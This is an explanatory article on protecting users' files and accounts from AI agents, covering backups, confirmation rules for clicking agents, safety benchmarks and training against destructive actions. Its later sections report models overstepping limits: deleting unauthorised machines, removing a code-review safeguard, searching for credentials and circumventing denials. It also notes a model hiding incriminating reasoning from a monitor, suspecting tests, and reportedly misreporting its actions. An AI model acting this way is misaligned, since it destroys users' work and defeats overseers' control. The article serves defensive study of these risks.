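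Knowing when to restore is the harder problem. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before a command that might change something. It restores the snapshot if the command reports an error and discards it if the command succeeds. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually succeeds, so this system would discard the snapshot Ana needed.

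*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. During a session, the agent can see what each command changed and return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%), with fewer questions to the user.

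Reviewing the changes at the end is easier than predicting what a command will do, because the review can list the files that would disappear. But a user who accepts the list without reading it still loses the files.

### Copies the agent cannot delete

Git, a trash folder and a backup protect against different losses. The table assumes that `old-scans` isn't in Git and that Ana stores product images with a cloud provider.

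| Where the copy is | Agent deletes `old-scans` | Agent erases the drive | Agent deletes the cloud images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git history in the project | No copy | Lost with the project | No copy |
| Trash on the same drive | Recoverable if the deletion used the trash | Lost | No copy |
| Snapshot the agent has no right to remove | Recoverable | Recoverable | No copy |
| Backup on another machine | Recoverable up to the last backup | Recoverable up to the last backup | Recoverable if the backup includes them |
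| Old versions kept by the cloud provider | No copy | No copy | Recoverable if the agent can't delete old versions |

Moving files to the trash is quick and suits most cleanups, but it doesn't free any space until someone empties the trash. An agent told to free 10 GB might then reasonably empty it. A harness that replaces deletion with moving files to the trash should therefore require separate approval for emptying it.

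A backup drive that stays connected has a similar weakness, and the Steam bug of 2015 erased one. Ana's backups are safer if a different machine fetches the files, or if the backup service lets her computer add copies but not remove them. The copies also have to be separate versions, because a folder that mirrors her disk will copy the deletion as well.

Cloud services can delay deletion in the same way. If Ana turns on versioning in Amazon's S3, an ordinary delete request hides a file but keeps its earlier versions. Permanently deleting a version requires a separate permission, which the agent's login doesn't need. A similar delay saved Nick Davidov's family photographs.

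Restoring a saved copy cannot undo some effects. If an agent emails customers and Ana then returns her laptop to an earlier snapshot, the emails have still gone out. The restored agent may have no record of them and may send them again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that even a correctly restored agent can hold assumptions that no longer match the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information over time and found that only 27 offered any way to undo a change. Fewer still could undo an effect outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

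Recovery also depends on noticing the loss before the copies expire. Among reports with information on when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, 10% noticed it later, and 8% had not noticed it. If a backup service keeps old versions for 30 days and the agent deletes a folder of tax records that Ana opens once a year, the last copy will probably be gone before she looks for the folder.

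## Rules for agents that click and type

Some programs and websites have no command line, so an agent has to operate them by mouse and keyboard. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a click, and the harness performs it and takes another screenshot. A denylist entry for `rm` doesn't stop the agent from deleting a folder this way, because the agent never writes a command. Developers instead write rules about kinds of action, such as buying or deleting, and about which sites and applications the agent may use.

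### What the harness receives

In OpenAI's computer tool, a click contains little more than a mouse button and a position, such as `x: 405, y: 157`. That point might hold a search box or a button that deletes every order in Ana's shop. The harness can't distinguish the two without information about the screen.

The screen can also change after someone approves the click. OpenAI's sample code allows only a left click inside the area of one control, and it looks up the control's position again just before clicking. This works because the harness can get the position from the browser. Another of OpenAI's tools identifies controls by name, so a rule can allow a click on "Create badge" wherever the button appears. Names are easier to match than positions, but a label such as "OK" or "Continue" doesn't show what the button does.

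OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and recommends letting the model write short scripts that operate the interface. One script can contain many clicks, so approving it is like approving `tidy.py`. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce their rules inside the functions the script uses to click and type.

A sandbox around the agent's commands may not help either. If the agent empties the trash by clicking in the file manager, the file manager, which runs with Ana's full rights, deletes the files. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, which describes how Codex operates Mac applications, warns that these actions can affect the system outside the project's workspace.

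### Which click empties the trash

Suppose Ana asks her agent to free up space on her laptop, and her only copy of `old-scans` is in the trash. The agent might take three steps.

| Action | What is at that position | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Click at (64, 820) | The trash icon | Opens the trash |
| Click at (1190, 140) | An "Empty" button | Opens a dialogue with a warning |
| Click at (760, 470) | "Empty Trash" in the dialogue | Permanently deletes the files |

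A rule that blocked the first click would prevent the agent from looking at what is in the trash. The third click seems the natural place to ask Ana, because it deletes the files and the dialogue has already described what will happen. But a rule that applies only to the third click depends on the dialogue appearing. Some file managers let users turn the warning off, and then the second click deletes everything.

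*MobileGrail* (2026), which presents a safety checker for phone agents, describes the same difficulty in Dropbox. Tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation, but tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file immediately. A checker can't be expected to memorise which buttons open a confirmation. *MobileGrail* therefore marks some actions as ambiguous and doesn't penalise the checker for blocking one of them even if a confirmation would have followed.

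By this reasoning, the rule for the trash should apply at the second click. The harness could show Ana the files and, if she approves, allow the third click for those files only. Prompting her a click too late can't save the scans, so it is better to risk prompting her too early, which takes only a few seconds of her time.

The last step might be a key press instead of a click. Enter often activates the highlighted button in a dialogue, but it starts a new line in a text editor. The model can also request several actions at once, so the click on "Empty" and the Enter key could arrive together, before the harness has taken another screenshot. OpenAI tells developers to stop such a batch before the first action that needs confirmation.

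### From Operator to the current categories

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its own. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that in a trial of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order.

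OpenAI's main response was to train Operator to ask the user for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world. On 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are so close that OpenAI may have assumed users catch every mistake they are asked about. But a user who checks only the wording of an email could easily miss that it is going to the wrong person.

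At a 92% rate, an agent that takes ten risky actions in a longer task would fail to ask at least once about 57% of the time, if the misses were independent.

Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave a rate of 91.0% for Operator's successor, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of the test's limitations. The agent did better on the most serious actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The card has no separate figure for deletion, and the rates don't count unnecessary questions.

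OpenAI now gives developers a longer list, with three levels of control.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent asks just before acting | Deleting local or cloud data; sending messages; financial transactions; installing new software; changing who has access to something |
| Permission in the original request is enough | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading, moving or renaming files; accepting an "are you sure?" warning from another program |

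Emptying the trash fits two of these levels, because the final click both deletes data and accepts an "are you sure?" warning. The list doesn't specify which level takes priority. Applying the stricter one would be safer, and Codex already does this when its command rules conflict. The agent would then ask Ana first even if she had written "empty the trash", which would help if she had forgotten about the scans but would otherwise be a nuisance.

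The list would also have covered some of Operator's serious errors better than others. Operator would clearly have had to ask the user before sending the email or ordering the food. Removing labels from emails is harder to classify, because the emails remain but Ana might have spent years sorting them. The medication reminder may count as a medical-care action, which also requires asking the user, but asking would help only if the user noticed the wrong date.

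OpenAI advises agents to complete all the safe work first and ask only when the next action is risky. The user can then review a finished draft or a filled shopping basket. But the agent has to ask before typing private information into a form, because OpenAI counts the typing itself as sending the data.

### Actions that Claude may not take

Anthropic forbids some actions outright in Claude in Chrome, which lets Claude operate web pages in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* includes making purchases, creating accounts, trading and permanently deleting files among its examples. A June 2026 version gives nearly the same examples but doesn't mention deletion.

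When an action is prohibited, the agent never asks for approval, so a distracted user cannot give it by mistake. But Ana then has to empty her own trash, and Claude still has to recognise which click would permanently delete the files.

Other actions always need the user's explicit permission. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into websites. Permission for everything else depends on the mode. "Automatically approve" works much like Claude Code's auto mode: each action gets a safety review, and Claude goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, this mode is the default in the browser's side panel for Cowork.

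### Blocked sites and applications

A rule about a website or an application is easier to apply than one about a click, because the harness can check an address or a program's name without interpreting a screenshot. Anthropic blocks Claude in Chrome from adult sites and known sources of pirated content, and requires permission for financial sites. It says it has probably missed some sites in these categories. Organisations can add their own blocklists or restrict Claude to approved sites. OpenAI advises developers to allow only the sites and actions a task needs.

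Codex asks before it uses each Mac application, and the user can choose "Always allow" to skip the question in future. Whatever the user chooses, Codex can't operate terminal applications or its own window, because doing so could bypass its other rules. It also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security prompts.

These rules are coarse. If Ana allows her email site so the agent can read her messages, the same permission covers the page where it could delete them. OpenAI partly addressed this in Operator with "watch mode", which paused the agent on certain sensitive sites, such as email, when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still listed the feature in September 2026. With watch mode, nobody has to predict which click will matter, but a user who has to watch every click saves much less time by using an agent.

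### Tests of harmful behaviour

Researchers have built several benchmarks to test how often these agents cause harm. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one of the earlier ones, OS-Harm, as covering harmful user requests, prompt injections, and misbehaviour by the model itself. *OSGuard* focuses on ordinary requests in ordinary environments, where the danger comes from how the agent carries out the task. It evaluates individual actions as well as whole runs. Checking the computer's state after a run can reveal a lost file even if the agent reports success.

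*SEAM* (2026) tests whether agents notice a danger that isn't apparent from any single screen. Its tasks involve everyday hazards such as allergies and medication interactions, and the agent has to combine two harmless-looking facts to recognise the danger. For example, a task might show a guest's nut allergy on one page and a cake's ingredients on another. The dangerous tasks are paired with harmless ones, so an agent can't do well simply by refusing to act. *SEAM* concludes that agents cause such harms even though they know about them.

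A confirmation prompt that showed Ana only the order for the cake wouldn't reveal the danger either.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also tested harm that builds up over several steps that each look legitimate. Claude Code running Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model carried out the harmful objective in 73.63% of cases. The objectives were deliberately harmful, and Claude Code works mainly through commands, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents that use the screen cause harm by accident.

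The most detailed results for current models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, sales and project management. It used ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to make the tasks difficult, but every task had a safe solution. The models ran with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user. The table shows the share of unintended outcomes.

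| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The transaction rate is higher than the overall rate, so OpenAI presumably calculated each category from its own set of tasks. The policy more than halved the older model's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, possibly because OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions.

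The policy worked best for transactions, which usually involve a recognisable step such as clicking "Buy". It worked less well for leaks of private data, perhaps because an agent can send a document to the wrong person without realising that anything in it is private. Destructive actions were rare even without the policy, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks, so a rate of 0.0% doesn't rule out an occasional deletion. An agent that stops to ask also presumably counts as safe, so the results don't count mistakes that a real user would approve.

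OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, an announcement for businesses, reports a larger improvement on an internal benchmark of its hardest business scenarios, where Astra produced 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap between OpenAI's two models in realistic work environments at only two to three times. That matches the figures with the confirmation policy, where 8.0% is 2.7 times 3.0%. Without the policy, the ratio is about 5.5. The smaller ratio is more relevant to users because they get the policy by default, but the larger one better reflects the models' own behavior.

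Long-running agents may need extra care. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents, powered by Astra, that each have their own cloud computer and browser. In one test, a dot carried out a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without anyone telling it. It moderately exceeded its permission in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe, and typical ones included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. A rule that accepts permission from the original request is riskier in a long series of tasks, because an agent may apply that permission to a later task.

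### When the screen doesn't show what can be undone

An agent told to ask before every irreversible step often can't tell which steps are irreversible. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), which classifies what actions in phone apps do, points out that users can reverse some actions at any time and some only within a certain period, and can't reverse others without outside help. Two apps can have identical "Delete" buttons, even though one keeps the deleted item for 30 days and the other erases it at once.

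*Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a group of actions that an agent can offset but not undo. If Ana's agent tells her customers that the shop is closing, it can send a correction, but they will already have read the first message. The paper describes a system that lets a user roll back an agent's work, with a preview that marks the effects it can't automatically reverse. Without those marks, a general "undo" button could make people less careful than they should be.

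In Microsoft's experimental agent system Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", so a second model decides whether to ask the user. Because agents of this kind do much of their work by clicking, that model makes many of the important decisions. It can make the same kinds of mistake as other classifiers, and it may have no way to find out whether an app keeps deleted files.

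OpenAI's categories are more practical than asking about every click that might be irreversible, because a screen usually shows that a button deletes or sends something, even if it doesn't show whether the user can undo it. Asking about every such click would be safer in theory, but it would produce so many questions that users would probably stop reading them. With the categories, the agent still asks some unnecessary questions about deletions that are easy to reverse, and it misses some actions, such as removing labels, that are hard to reverse but don't look like deletion.

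Developers can also reduce the number of questions by making more actions reversible. If Ana's scans were in a snapshot that the agent couldn't delete, the harness could let the agent empty the trash without asking, and ask only about emails and payments.

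## Training models to avoid destructive actions

A rule in the harness or the kernel can only stop an action after the model has proposed it. Developers can also train the model to propose fewer destructive actions. They don't have to list every dangerous operation, because a model may apply what it has learned to commands, clicks and scripts that were not in its training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe the behaviour the companies want. OpenAI's system cards describe one way of teaching part of that behaviour, along with tests of the results.

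### Rewarding an agent for keeping the user's edits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. If *R*(*τ*) is the score for an attempt *τ*, training tries to raise the average score over all the attempts the model might make:

E[*R*(*τ*)].

A developer can teach a prohibition by giving a better score to attempts that respect it.

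OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt something destructive when the user edited files while the agent was working. Suppose an agent is redesigning a page of Ana's shop, and she corrects a price in the same file. The agent finds a line it didn't write, assumes it is an error and restores its own version, which erases her correction.

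During training, OpenAI had another model play the user and make edits that conflicted with the agent's work. OpenAI rewarded the agent if it did not revert these edits. An agent that did nothing would also get this reward, so OpenAI presumably rewarded finishing the task as well, though this isn't in the system card. OpenAI also used this method for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex.

This training teaches the model to avoid losing recent edits in a shared workspace. It gives no direct practice in checking where `$HOME` points, recognising that a folder of old scans has no backup, or leaving a live database alone. An agent can also delete the wrong directory by mistake when there is no conflicting edit to notice. The training helps in these cases only if the model applies a more general lesson about other people's work.

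### What the avoidance scores measure

OpenAI tests this behaviour by placing user changes and data in a task and checking whether the model overwrites them. A higher score is better.

| System card | Model | Avoidance score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
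| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.90 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5, repeated for comparison | 0.88 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model | 0.81 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest | 0.73 |

In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, written when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, thezvi welcomed the improvement but pointed out that a model that avoids destructive actions 88% of the time still fails to avoid them 12% of the time. OpenAI deliberately plants the conflicts in its test, and most ordinary sessions don't contain one, so 12% is not the failure rate in ordinary work.

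The scores are only roughly comparable across cards. Those that OpenAI repeated between November and April didn't change, which suggests that the test stayed much the same. But the largest rise, from 0.76 to 0.88, came when OpenAI also instructed Codex to discuss conflicting edits with the user before continuing, so we can't tell from the score how much of the improvement came from training.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company tested and released earlier models with extra cautious prompting, and trained GPT-5.6 to do without it. Sol's lower score may therefore partly reflect the missing prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had the prompt when it scored 0.88. It also doesn't give the number of test cases, so small differences may be due to chance.

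A model can also avoid overwriting anything by giving up on the task, so a second score in the July card counts only attempts that preserve the data and complete the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. In about half of the cases where GPT-5.5 preserved the user's data, it did not complete the task correctly.

### Undoing only the agent's own work

Cleaning up is harder than leaving an edit alone, because the agent has to remove some changes and keep others. If Ana dislikes the redesign and asks the agent to undo it, the agent should remove its own changes from the past hour but keep the price she corrected during that time.

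OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training models to avoid destructive actions when simulated user work is mixed in with the agent's own. OpenAI tested the models on long, difficult sessions and later added results for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
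| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor at leaving edits alone, but worse at preserving them during a cleanup. Training for one situation evidently did not prepare the model for the other, though the two seem closely related. The scores rose once OpenAI trained specifically for cleanups. A model with a good avoidance score may therefore still be careless with a different kind of deletion.

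Models can also show faults in ordinary work that these tests miss. GPT-5.5 had the highest avoidance score of any model in the table, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that it was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own, to ignore limits on what it could change, and to take action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these cases were minor.

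### Overreach in GPT-5.6

These findings came from a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding sessions. The company keeps the start of a real session, has the new model produce the next turn, and uses another model to imitate the tools' responses so that the new model can't damage anything real. A monitoring model then rates the turn's severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Severity 4 requires a broader misaligned plan.

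In June 2026, OpenAI reported in a preview of the GPT-5.6 card that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The full card, published on 9 July, adds that Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and that the increase was similar in size in real internal use. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and observed no severity 4 actions by Sol.

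In one of the card's examples, Sol couldn't find the three virtual machines a user had told it to delete. It chose three others without asking, killed running programs and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

A policy that compared each target with the three authorised names would have blocked all three deletions, no matter how strongly the model tended to complete the task.

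OpenAI suspects the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence when it used the most reasoning. The company values persistence because it lets an agent work through errors on a long task. But an agent may treat a missing machine as another error to work through when it should stop and ask. OpenAI advised users to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work, particularly in long sessions. Within days of the full card's release, users reported deleted files.

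### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI repeated the simulation for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using 54,218 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that the monitor flagged.

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |

Astra's rate of serious flags was less than half of Sol's, but the risk still grows with the number of tasks. If a user's tasks resembled these and were independent, the chance of at least one serious flag in 1,000 tasks would be about 47% for Astra (1 − (1 − 0.00063)¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 74% for Sol. These figures cover more than lost files, because severity 3 also includes leaking data and turning off security monitoring.

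Some of Astra's improvement could come from how OpenAI measured it. The monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra includes less incriminating information there than Sol. This matters less for deletions, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive actions without the reasoning. Astra also mentioned in 9.6% of tasks that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags.

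Astra didn't improve in every respect. It searched for credentials more often than Sol, and in one flagged case it changed a script that allowed only reviewed code to reach live users. The user had asked for an emergency release but hadn't explicitly approved removing that protection.

A later model can also be worse than the one before it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Astra's planned successor did not meet safety standards. According to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026), the model acted without users' permission in internal tests and did not accurately report what it had done.

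### Training compared with external rules

The best argument for training is that a model can apply what it learned to situations its developers never wrote down. Two tests that OpenAI built after training Astra provide some evidence of this. Each test starts just after something has blocked the agent.

In one test, after Codex's Auto-review denied an action, Sol retried something similar or tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. In a second test, the agent met a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" error. In 64% of runs, Sol looked for another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent, compared with 19% for Astra. The stakes in the second test were mostly low.

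No denylist could anticipate every barrier of this kind, so the drop from 64% to 19% is valuable. But 19% is far too high for a limit that must always hold. OpenAI warns that even a test without failures doesn't prove that a model will respect every restriction.

Training raises a model's average score, but a model with an excellent average can still make a rare, disastrous mistake. A user also can't look up what a model has learned about a particular folder. If Ana finds a gap in her deny rules, she can add one within a minute, but the developer has to retrain the model to change its behavior.

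Training models to be persistent can make it harder to train them to avoid destructive actions. Developers reward models for completing tasks and try to discourage unnecessary questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, for example, describes a test for agents that seek confirmation to avoid work they could already do. Both aims are reasonable, but together they can push a model to act when it should stop. A more persistent agent may also make more attempts after a refusal.

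Training and external checks therefore work best together. If a model proposes a destructive action in a fraction *p* of tasks, and the checks miss a fraction *m* of those actions, damage occurs in

*pm*

of all tasks. Halving either number halves the damage, as long as the other stays the same. In practice *m* may rise as training improves, because the mistakes that a careful model still makes are likely to look reasonable to a reviewer as well.

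### Instructions in the prompt

Developers and users can also write a prohibition in the prompt, such as "Never delete anything in `old-scans`". The harness doesn't enforce this prohibition, so its effect depends on how well the model has learned to follow instructions.

Until GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained its models for agents that operate a screen to follow a single policy on when to ask for confirmation. It then began training them to follow whatever confirmation policy their instructions contain. OpenAI can now correct a policy without retraining the model, and developers can write stricter ones for their own products. The models follow these policies well but not perfectly. In tests of general confirmations, GPT-5.4 scored 0.94 and Sol 0.93.

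In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, the confirmation policy that helped Sol also helped the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, whose rate of destructive actions fell from 2.4% to zero. Sol weakened security settings in 8.1% of cases without the policy and 1.9% with it. But the policy didn't reduce Sol's rate of disrupting services, which went from 0.8% to 1.0%.

The wording of instructions also affects how often an agent takes harmful actions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit restriction, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems. But the comparison suggests that stating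 a limit can prevent most violations, though not all.

A prompt can also make an agent less careful, as instructions to be persistent sometimes did with Sol. If Ana tells her agent to keep going until the disk has 10 GB free, she may encourage it to work around obstacles that should make it stop. She could also tell it to ask her if clearing the cache doesn't free enough space, which gives it an acceptable way to leave the task unfinished. She would still need a backup of `old-scans`, or a limit that the agent can't override, because one mistake could destroy her only copies.
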